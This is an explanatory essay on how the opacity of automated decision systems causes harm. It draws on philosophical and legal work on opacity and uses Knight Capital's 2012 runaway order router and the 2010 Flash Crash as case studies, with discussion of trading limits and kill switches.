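# Opacity of automated decision systems as a source of harm

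## What opacity means and how it could cause harm

Opacity means that a person does not know, or cannot find out, how an automated system arrives at its results. Lenders, welfare agencies, employers, courts and trading firms use software to make decisions or guide the people who make them. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) lists pretrial detention, sentencing, child welfare, credit, employment and tax auditing among the fields where institutions had adopted or were considering such tools. Much criticism of these systems concerns prejudice or bad data. The worry about opacity is that software can harm people without anyone intending it, because those who run it, or those whose cases it handles, do not know what rule it follows.

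An *automated decision system* is software that makes or strongly shapes a decision by applying rules that people wrote or that it learned from data. The *rule* is the function *f* that the system actually applies to turn everything it takes in about a case, *x*, into an outcome, *f(x)*. The documents may describe a different function. For example, if a bank's policy says that late payments count against a customer for two years but the code counts them for three, the rule is three years. An employee who believes the policy is worse off than one who has read nothing. An *operator* is the organisation or person that runs the system and answers for its use. An *affected person* is anyone whose money, work, benefits or rights the decision changes.

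### Opaque to whom, and why

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, though people often speak of it as a property of the system alone. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called a process opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know everything relevant about it at that time. A credit model can be clear to the engineer who built it but opaque to the loan officer and the applicant.

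Müller distinguishes three depths of opacity. Opacity is "shallow" when the affected person does not know the reasons for a decision but the operator could find them out. A bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided" could choose to give the reasons instead. In "standard" or black-box opacity, the experts do not know the reasons either. Müller's example is the neural network, a model that adjusts its many internal connections during training and picks up patterns its programmers cannot explain. "Deep" opacity would remain even for a perfect expert. For instance, no analyst can guarantee that a set of personal records is anonymous, because a future method or a second set of records might reveal who the people are.

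Deep opacity in this sense concerns what someone might one day extract from data, so it bears more on privacy than on a refused loan or a trading loss. In those two cases, the useful question is whether the operator could have found out the rule by trying. Müller's distinction between deep and standard opacity is slightly unclear, because the account of standard opacity also covers things that experts could not learn "even after research".

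Jenna Burrell's paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), which most later writers on the subject cite, sorts opacity by its cause:

- **Deliberate secrecy.** A lender refuses to publish its scoring formula, saying that the formula is a trade secret or that applicants would game it.
- **Lack of technical skill.** A benefits claimant obtains the source code of the program that cut a payment, and cannot read it.
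- **The scale and complexity of learned models.** A bank's own engineers cannot say which combination of several thousand inputs led their fraud model to block a card.

The cause of opacity limits which remedies can work. A court order can end secrecy, and a competent adviser can make up for a claimant's lack of skill, but neither will make a very large model readable. Burrell's list also leaves out cases where the rule is short and staff could read it, but nobody has.

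### What not knowing can do

The most obvious danger is that mistakes last longer. Strandburg describes two ways institutions usually deal with a rule that fits some cases badly. The people who draft it can read it through in advance and try to imagine where it will go wrong, and the officials who apply it can use their judgement in cases the drafters never considered. A model that nobody can read weakens both safeguards. Its developers can still examine the training data, the inputs, the outcome it predicts and its test scores, and Strandburg thinks they should, but this is no substitute for following the logic of the rule. The official using the model cannot tell whether it already accounts for some unusual fact, and so has no sound basis for departing from its output. Strandburg compares a fixed blood-alcohol limit, which a court can apply without knowing the reason for it, with a recommended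 sentence, whose basis a judge must know before departing from it.

Good test scores do not show that a model predicts what its user needs to know. A judge deciding on bail might want to know how likely a defendant is to commit a serious crime if released. The available records may show only arrests, for any crime, which Strandburg calls a loose and biased proxy. A model could predict arrests very well and still mislead the judge, who may not know that it predicts arrests. Opacity makes such errors harder to catch, but how much harder depends on what else the operator does to find them. Testers can find faults in an unreadable model by feeding it cases and checking the results, and people overlook errors even in rules they could easily read.

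People affected by a decision have a different problem, because they need to know the reasons for it in order to contest it. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, notes that opaque decisions are harder to negotiate and more likely to go unchallenged when they are wrong. They are also hard to adapt to. For example, a job applicant who doesn't know they were rejected for weak references may spend a year on a course that doesn't help, when they could have found better referees before trying again.

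Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On this account, a factor is a cause if changing it, while the other causes stay the same, changes the outcome or its probability. If an application is refused but the same application with stronger references would have led to an offer, the references explain the refusal. Someone can know this without seeing any code. They might also learn nothing from a true account of how the system works, as in Vaassen's example of telling a rejected applicant that the application activated node 64879508, which in turn activated one numbered node and inhibited another.

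Vaassen argues that an opaque system can wrong people even if its decisions are accurate and open to appeal. The argument uses an imaginary system called GOV-1, which screens every applicant for a government job from a questionnaire. It chooses candidates at least as well as any human team, other software or combination of the two. Rejected applicants can demand a second assessment without AI, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody can tell how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government career therefore cannot know whether to focus on high grades, an exchange programme or a post in the student union, and cannot sensibly weigh that career against other goals, such as starting a family. On Vaassen's view, the student has lost some control over their life, which is a loss of autonomy and a wrong in itself. The student is also less responsible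 for how things turn out, because people are less responsible for results they had no reliable way to influence.

Vaassen's argument covers life-changing decisions and requires only that people know the dependable patterns. They should know that a degree is nearly always necessary, for example, but not that some quirk of a username adds 0.02 percent to one rare candidate's chances. The argument still applies when the rule depends on traits that nobody can change, because a student who learned of such a rule could at least plan for another career. Someone who counts only lost money, jobs or liberty as harm will find no victim in the GOV-1 story, so the argument depends on giving autonomy some weight of its own. If autonomy has that weight, making a system more accurate does not remove the objection to its opacity.

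### Ignorance, negligence and intent

What a person knew affects how others judge what the person did. Müller illustrates this with the runner Oscar Pistorius, who in 2013 shot Reeva Steenkamp through a closed toilet door and said he had taken her for a burglar. A court first convicted him of culpable homicide for negligence. A later court changed the conviction to murder, finding that he had meant to kill whoever was behind the door. Both courts were judging the same shots, and the argument was about what he believed, intended and should have known.

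The same distinctions apply to software. Suppose an agency's program underpays disabled claimants. If the agency tested the program properly and no reasonable test would have found the fault, the harm came from ignorance. If a routine comparison with the previous year's payments would have exposed the fault and nobody made one, the harm came from negligence. If a manager knew about the shortfall and left the program running because it saved money, the harm came from intent, even if the claimants couldn't tell what had happened and the program's opacity helped hide the manager's decision.

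An operator who installs a model, aware that no one can explain it, has taken a known risk, even if the particular error that follows was unforeseeable. Müller's view that nobody can be responsible for what they cannot know therefore excuses operators too easily if taken alone. Strandburg wants the people who set a decision system's goals to establish, before they adopt a tool, what information each person involved will be able to get and whether that is enough to hold anyone to account, and skipping that step can also be negligent.

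Four questions separate these possibilities in a real case, whether the system trades shares or pays out benefits:

1. Who lacked knowledge of which rule?
2. Why did they lack it?
3. Would knowing it have prevented or reduced the harm?
4. Did anyone know or intend the outcome?

The third question, whether disclosure would have prevented the harm, is the easiest to skip and usually the hardest to answer, because it concerns events that never took place. A family that loses its benefits under a harsh rule may be no better off for having read the rule beforehand. If so, the harm comes from the rule's content, and publishing the rule would have done little beyond improving the family's chance to protest.

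### The comparison with human decision-makers

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics may be holding software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Judges and loan officers act partly on hunches and first impressions. They are often mistaken about their own motives and good at finding respectable reasons for their decisions afterwards. Appeal courts are reluctant to disturb a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, so that part of a judgment goes largely unexamined.

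Zerilli and colleagues favour some right to an explanation, but they disagree about how detailed it should be. They argue that a refused applicant needs the kind of reasons people give one another, such as which factors counted and how heavily. A description of a neural network's internals would help the applicant about as little as a scan of a judge's brain. They also consider the objection that one algorithm may make decisions about millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's decisions also bind a whole country, so the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine is deciding.

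Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI decision-makers should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise seems weaker, because two equally opaque decision-makers may both be less transparent than they should be. Vaassen's argument implies this, since a hiring committee that keeps its criteria secret does the same damage to an applicant's plans as GOV-1 would. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation.

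Strandburg replies that the comparison with a single mind misses the purpose of giving reasons. The law requires reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error, and it never relied on them to report their thoughts accurately. In the United States, an agency that makes a regulation ordinarily has to publish its proposal with the supporting data and reasoning, invite comments, respond to the major criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. A court can strike down the regulation if the explanation is inadequate. Such a document isn't the product of one mind, and nobody reads it to learn what an official privately thought. Having to write out the reasons exposes gaps in them and lets outsiders challenge them.

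This seems right, and it moves the burden of explanation from the software to the institution. An agency may be unable to trace one result through a model but still able to say why it chose that training data, that proxy and that way of combining the model's output with an official's judgement. Strandburg accepts, though, that the democratic part of the argument is weaker against private firms, whose customers have no comparable right to set the firm's goals. Reasons can also be empty, so a duty to give them does little good unless someone with the power to object reads them. Zerilli and colleagues recall a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even when the reason was only that the stranger had to make copies.

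### How well financial firms understand their own systems

Operators can also lack a full understanding of the systems they use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents 118 responses to a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only "partial understanding" of the AI technologies in their operations, and 34% reported "complete understanding".

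Firms were describing themselves, and a firm that misunderstands a system will have trouble noticing. The question also covered all of a firm's AI at once. The median firm had nine uses for AI, and firms rated 62% of all uses as low in materiality, meaning that little in the business depended on them. A firm that reported "partial understanding" might therefore be a bank that cannot explain its lending model, or one that understands all of its AI except a purchased chatbot.

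The Bank of England attributed the shortfall in understanding largely to models bought from other companies, which firms understood less well than the ones they had built. Some of this ignorance therefore has a commercial cause and little to do with the mathematics of large models, since a supplier may know a good deal that its customer does not. The shortfall remained even though 81% of the firms using AI applied some method of explaining their models, most often one that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Of the same firms, 84% had named a person accountable for their AI framework, so a fair number must have made someone accountable for technology that the firm only partly understood.

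A fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, puts AI use at 86%, up from 75% in 2024. The survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) points out, and firms with no interest in AI may not have replied. Firms also appear to rely more on suppliers for their most important systems. More than half of these systems now involve AI from outside, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The 2024 figures imply a share of about a third, although the two surveys may not have counted in quite the same way. If bought-in models were the main reason firms only partly understood their AI in 2024,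 that reason has probably grown stronger.

Jakubowski also reports that firms still make limited use of AI for autonomous trading. But firms automated trading long before they used AI for it, with programs whose rules people wrote by hand, and those programs can also be opaque to their operators. Four terms help explain what these programs do. An *order* is an instruction to buy or sell an amount of an asset, either at a stated price or at the best available. A *position* is the amount of an asset that a trader holds (a long position) or owes (a short position). *Liquidity* is the ease with which traders can buy or sell an asset quickly without moving its price much. A *market maker* is a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell an asset, aiming to profit from the gap between its two prices.

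## Knight Capital's runaway order router, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers ran code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight was a market maker that also handled orders for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade, and it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The software at fault followed rules that people at Knight had written by hand and could have read, not rules learned from data.

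The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its settled case against Knight. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### One router, two rules

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's systems and sent out one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on where it found liquidity. For a customer who wanted to buy 500 shares, it might send an order for 200 to one venue and an order for 300 to another.

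SMARS once had a function named Power Peg. A counter added up the shares that its child orders had traded and stopped the function when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still trigger it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete. Knight did not retest the function, and the fault did no damage for seven years because nobody used it.

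In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new SMARS code to let its customers join the Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that tells the router which function to run. Reusing the flag was safe only if Power Peg had been removed from every server. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

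The scheme opened on 1 August, and orders began to arrive with the flag set to "yes". A simplified order for 500 shares shows how much depended on which server received it:

| Stage | Updated server | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives with the flag set to "yes" | The flag starts the new retail code | The flag starts Power Peg |
| The router looks for shares | It sends child orders for 500 shares | It sends child orders for 500 shares |
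| Knight has bought 500 shares | The router stops | No count reaches Power Peg, so the router sends more child orders |
| Knight has bought 5,000 shares | This never happens | The router is still sending child orders |

Another part of Knight's systems did register that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

If a rule is the function a system actually applies, SMARS had two rules that morning, and Knight's staff knew of only one. None of Burrell's three causes of opacity explains why they didn't know about the other. Nobody was hiding the code from them, Knight employed people who could read it, and it was not too complex to follow. Comparing the software on the eight servers would have exposed the difference, but nobody did so.

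Nobody outside Knight has fully explained why one server did not receive the new code. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account, blames an installation script that failed to connect to the server, skipped it and still reported success. The account is second- or third-hand and describes ten servers where the SEC counted eight, so it is weak evidence. If the story about the script is true, the technician was less careless than the SEC's version suggests, because a careful person would have checked whether the installation had succeeded, and the script wrongly reported that it had.

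### What the faulty server did to the market

In the first 45 minutes of trading, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks. They left Knight with an unwanted long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

Most of the damage to Knight came from its effect on prices. Popper (2012) reported the next day, in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, that the firm's purchases had pushed many stocks up and that it then had to sell them for less. Even the first estimate of the loss, $440 million, was well above Knight's revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter. Its shares fell by 32% on the day of the accident and by a further 63% the day after. In July 2013 it merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

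The errant trades also affected other traders, giving some worse prices than they would otherwise have had and others better ones. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading during the 45 minutes and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight said that the errant trades had hurt none of its customers, which may be true, since the people at risk were anyone trading those stocks. An investor who bought near the top could not tell that much of the demand came from a faulty server. Publishing Knight's routing rules beforehand would not have helped such an investor, because Knight would have published the rules it thought the server was following.

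### What Knight's staff could see

From 8:01 that morning, orders that some customers had sent for early trading caused an internal system to email a group of Knight staff about an error in SMARS, described as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

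Once trading began, the unwanted shares piled up in the 33 Account, an internal account where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the positions Knight built up that morning were worth more than 3,000 times that amount. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

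Senior staff noticed the problem at the opening on a risk monitor called PMON. The monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened and raised no alarms. It did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. When trading was heavy, as on 1 August, it fell behind and its figures became inaccurate. Knight's managers could see that something was badly wrong, but they did not know the cause and had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a failing system from the market.

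Knight relied mainly on its technology team to diagnose the problem while SMARS went on trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly, which made matters worse. The old software had been harmless before the scheme opened because orders were not setting off Power Peg, but now orders were arriving with the flag set to "yes", and they started Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

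The team's attempt to stop the losses is the clearest evidence that ignorance of the rule did harm at Knight. The team was wrong about what the old code would do, so removing the new code added to the losses. The SEC did not state when the team removed the code or how much Knight lost afterwards, so the size of the extra harm is unknown.

The rollback was also understandable. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw points out that people commonly go back to the last working version when new software fails. He also objects that people treat the SEC's findings as an explanation of the accident when they are a list of broken rules. Saying that staff should have read the emails does not explain why they didn't. An explanation would have to consider whether the same messages appeared on ordinary days and whether the people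 who got them had any reason to trust them. The warning signs seem obvious to anyone who already knows how the morning ended, and Allspaw thinks this hindsight makes reasonable people look reckless.

Hindsight is a reasonable defence for missing the warning in the emails. "Power Peg disabled" sounds reassuring if anything, and some recipients may never have heard of a function that Knight gave up in 2003. But it is a poor defence for the missing limits, because the SEC had described this kind of accident two and a half years before it happened.

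### The market access rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, a January 2010 proposal, describes a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC argued that automatic checks could block such orders before they reached an exchange.

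The proposal became Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash of that May had shown how fast prices could fall across a whole market. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access to one. They must have automatic controls that reject two kinds of order before it reaches the market:

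- orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones.

The SEC's final release (2010) explains that the limits should count all the orders a firm has sent, including any that have not yet led to a trade, because a fast system can run up a large exposure before the results come back. PMON could not have met this requirement, since it showed only completed trades and could not block orders.

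Knight had to comply with the first parts of the rule from July 2011, and its staff concluded that it was complying. They had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the rule requires. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC found that the chief executive had believed it stated that Knight's controls and procedures complied with the rule.

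Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Nobody at Knight intended the outcome, and nobody seems to have foreseen it. The SEC found that the firm had broken the rules "willfully", but in US securities law the word means only that a person knew what they were doing, not that they knew it was against the rules. "Negligence" describes the case better than "ignorance" alone. A second look at the installation would have taken little effort, and the SEC thought that either this or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the event.

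The case was the SEC's first under the rule. Knight accepted a formal censure and a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost. It also had to pay for an independent consultant to examine its order routers, its capital limits, its plans for handling incidents, and how it wrote and installed software. Knight had to carry out the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives, and the consultant had to return later to check that the changes were working.

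The SEC used a rule about risk limits to criticise how Knight managed its code. The law firm WilmerHale noticed this in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, which compares some of the charges to Regulation SCI, then only a proposed set of requirements for the design and testing of important market systems. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, on jrvarma.in, J. R. Varma thinks that the worst mistake was the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005, five years before the rule existed, and that missing a server was perhaps the least serious. Varma suspects that the SEC added a long list of other failings because it found it awkward to fine a firm $12 million only because a technician had failed to copy a file.

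### Whether a hard stop would have been enough

Some of those failings suggest a different explanation of the loss, in which opacity hardly matters. All complex software has faults, and Knight's was expensive because nothing stopped the router. A limit that cut it off in the first minute would have kept the loss small, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed.

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) lists four controls that might have contained the loss: a cap on the number of orders in a given period, a "kill switch" that halts trading, a limit on the position a firm can build up in a day, and a limit on the money it can lose. None of them requires knowing what the code does. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit of $2 million on the 33 Account would probably have been reached within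 seconds. Knight already had the technology, since it automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader quoted in Advanced Trading, found it "shocking" that the problem could go on for 30 minutes.

Knowing about a problem is also of little use to a firm that cannot stop it. In 2009 a firm trading through the American broker Southwest Securities went far over its credit limit. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but Southwest could not respond in time, and it reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million.

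The Chicago Fed's interviews with more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and other market professionals give a more general reason to favour limits. Every exchange, and two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money, had seen at least one algorithm run out of control. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes. At one firm, the repair for the first runaway algorithm introduced the bug that caused the second. If faults are this varied, a safeguard that works whatever the cause is more useful than trying to foresee each one.

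Varma objects to one of the controls that the SEC wanted, because Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, and code that takes its instructions only from other code does not normally check them again, just as a program does not ask for the customer's password at every step. But the 212 orders that reached SMARS were valid, and the trouble started inside it. The SEC's main example of a missing control was a comparison between the orders leaving SMARS and those that had entered it, which no earlier check could have made.

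Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set out the choice between better testing and better limits as a formula:

expected loss = *P(F)* × *P(H | F, A)* × *E[S | H]*

Here *P(F)* is the chance that the system fails, *P(H | F, A)* is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level *A*, and *E[S | H]* is the average loss when harm occurs. Testing code reduces *P(F)*, while a hard stop reduces *P(H | F, A)* and, in practice, *E[S | H]* as well, because it stops losses from growing.

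Srivastava and Sah estimate that a system able to halt trading within five minutes, together with human approval of unusual orders, would have reduced Knight's expected loss to about $74 million. They estimate that much better testing would have reduced it to $45 million. These figures aren't reliable enough to establish which approach is better, because the inputs are largely assumptions. For example, Srivastava and Sah get a 98% chance of failure by treating Knight's $440 million loss as an average over many such days, but a probability can't be estimated that way from a single morning. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer for the halt. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute the router ran, so five minutes would have cost roughly $50 million.

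A hard stop would therefore have prevented most of Knight's losses even if nobody understood the code. But it works only if someone sets the limit sensibly, which takes a different kind of knowledge. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) advises firms to base their limits on a customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to be ready to justify the figures they choose.

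Merrill Lynch shows that a trading limit can be set too high to have any effect. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) attributes at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 to the bank. According to Markets Media, Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. It had set other limits as high as 25 million shares, and it cut these to 50,000 after the SEC began to investigate. Merrill's staff could have seen the problem with the first limit without reading any code, by comparing it with a normal day's trading.

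Limits also miss faults that develop slowly. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could spot a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position gradually. A tighter limit would catch more of these, but it would also halt more legitimate trading. Two months after Knight's accident, industry experts at a public SEC discussion agreed that firms should have kill switches but not on how to design them, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*. Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, wondered whether a "blunter but simpler" device would be best. The experts wanted several layers, with time for explanation before a switch cut anyone off. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012) takes its title from a warning by Nasdaq executive Anna Ewing, who supported the idea but called it "layered" and "complex".

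Even with a well-chosen limit, staff must decide what to do once it has tripped. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour, and the bank later paid a $7 million penalty for it (SEC, 2015). Goldman had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing orders when too many went out at once, but an employee lifted several of these blocks that day, according to Advisor.ca's report on the SEC's findings. Firms sometimes have good reason to lift a block, and the SEC lets them change a limit after it has tripped if they record why. But nobody can judge whether lifting a block is safe without some idea of what triggered it.

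If a stop had cut off SMARS at 9:31, Knight would have lost far less, but its engineers would still have had to work out what was wrong. They might well have chosen the same repair, which put the old code back on all eight servers. The router would then have started overtrading again as soon as they reconnected it, and the stop would have tripped again. The stop would have kept the loss from each attempt small, but Knight could not have safely reopened its retail business until somebody found Power Peg.

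## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and then recovered in little more than half an hour. Schapiro (2010) told a Senate committee that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 3.9% for the day at 2:42 p.m. and 9.16% five minutes later. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were close to normal again.

In the Flash Crash, each firm could know its own trading rule, but none knew what effect all the firms' rules would have together. This differs from the Knight Capital case, in which staff did not know what their own firm's software would do.

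The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, wrote it with SEC staff and published it on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings and adds a study of who traded with whom.

### A sale of 75,000 contracts

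The E-mini is a futures contract that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so an investor who owns a broad range of shares can sell E-minis as a hedge. If share prices fall, the gain on the futures offsets some of the loss on the shares.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day of unusually volatile prices and thinning liquidity, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. The staff report did not name the company, but Nautilus's *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas and calls the order "large but basically unremarkable". "Unremarkable" is doubtful, since the sale produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position since the start of the year.

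The selling was done by a program that was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly this completed the order. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, quotes press coverage that attributes the program to Barclays and its settings to Waddell & Reed. If that is right, Waddell & Reed, the seller, knew the rule because it had chosen the settings.

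High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. These firms use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they seldom hold a position for long. Long-term investors bought too, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the matching shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

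By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the orders waiting to buy E-minis totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the figure at the start of the day. A CME safeguard called Stop Logic then halted trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then set the reopening price. The E-mini steadied and soon began to recover.

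Many individual shares and ETFs kept falling. According to the staff report, trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved beyond certain limits, so that employees could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm but took its orders out of the market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes trades at a penny or at $100,000. These prices were "stub quotes", which market makers had posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept.

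After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from a reference price, so many other bad trades stood. Suppose a share traded at $40 before the crash and an investor had left a stop-loss order to sell it if it fell to $36. Once the share fell that far, the order would sell it at the best price available, which could be much lower than $36. The exchanges would have cancelled a sale at $15 but let one at $17 stand.

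The exchanges chose the 60% cut-off for cancelling trades only after the crash, so nobody trading that afternoon could know which trades would stand. Better disclosure could prevent that kind of ignorance, and in September 2010 the SEC approved new rules for cancelling trades (Federal Register, 2010).

Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*, argue that the losses from such failures tend to fall on people who cannot afford good defences. Trading records give this argument some support, since many of the trades at extreme prices came from small investors' orders, including stop-loss orders. The paper is unreliable on the mechanics of the crash, however, because it describes the selling program as a buying program.

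### How a volume target can feed on itself

Selling in proportion to volume is normally cautious, because a busy market can usually absorb more. But volume counts every trade, including those in which traders repeatedly resell the same contracts. According to the staff report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 E-minis in the 14 seconds before the halt, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Much of their trading was with one another, which the report likened to passing a hot potato.

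A simplified example shows how this could speed up the selling. Suppose there are two markets, each with 10,000 contracts a minute of trading unrelated to the program. In the first, every contract the program sells goes to an investor who keeps it. In the second, fast traders resell each contract to one another, so it changes hands ten times within the minute, including the program's sale.

| Minute | Program sells, if investors keep the contracts | Total volume | Program sells, if each contract trades ten times | Total volume |
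|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |

Over the four minutes the program sells 3,858 contracts in the first market and 8,144 in the second, although no additional investor in the second market wants to hold them. If *S* is the number sold in one minute and *n* is the number of times each contract trades, the number sold in the next minute is:

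0.09 × (10,000 + *n* × *S*)

Sales settle at about 989 a minute when *n* = 1 and climb towards 9,000 a minute when *n* = 10. Once *n* passes 1/0.09, or about 11, the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell.

This feedback's effect on the day is harder to estimate. Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged about 99 E-minis a second, and at that pace the program's 9% target would have meant selling roughly 530 a minute. It sold about 2,700 a minute between 2:32 and 2:45, so if it kept to its target, the market was about five times as busy as usual. High-frequency traders contributed to that volume, but so did everyone else trading on an alarming afternoon. High-frequency traders' share of E-mini volume was 29% on 6 May, down from 34% over the previous three days. The 14-second burst also came too late to explain most of the 35,000 contracts the program had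 already sold.

### What the high-frequency traders did

To study how the fast firms behaved, Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential CME records of every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May. The records identified the accounts on both sides of each trade. More than 15,000 accounts had traded.

No trader in this market was officially required to make markets, so the researchers identified intermediaries by their behaviour. These were accounts that traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, had end-of-day positions averaging no more than 5% of their trading volume, and kept their holdings within a narrow range during the day. The researchers called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They classified the accounts by their behaviour before 6 May, so an account that traded differently during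 the crash stayed in its group.

The researchers then measured how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second:

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + Σβᵢ Δ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the number of contracts the group holds in second *t*, Δ*y*ₜ is the change in that number, and Δ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ is the price change *i* seconds earlier, for every *i* from 0 to 20. α is a constant and εₜ is an error term. The group tends to buy in the same second as the price rises if β₀ is positive, or as it falls if β₀ is negative.

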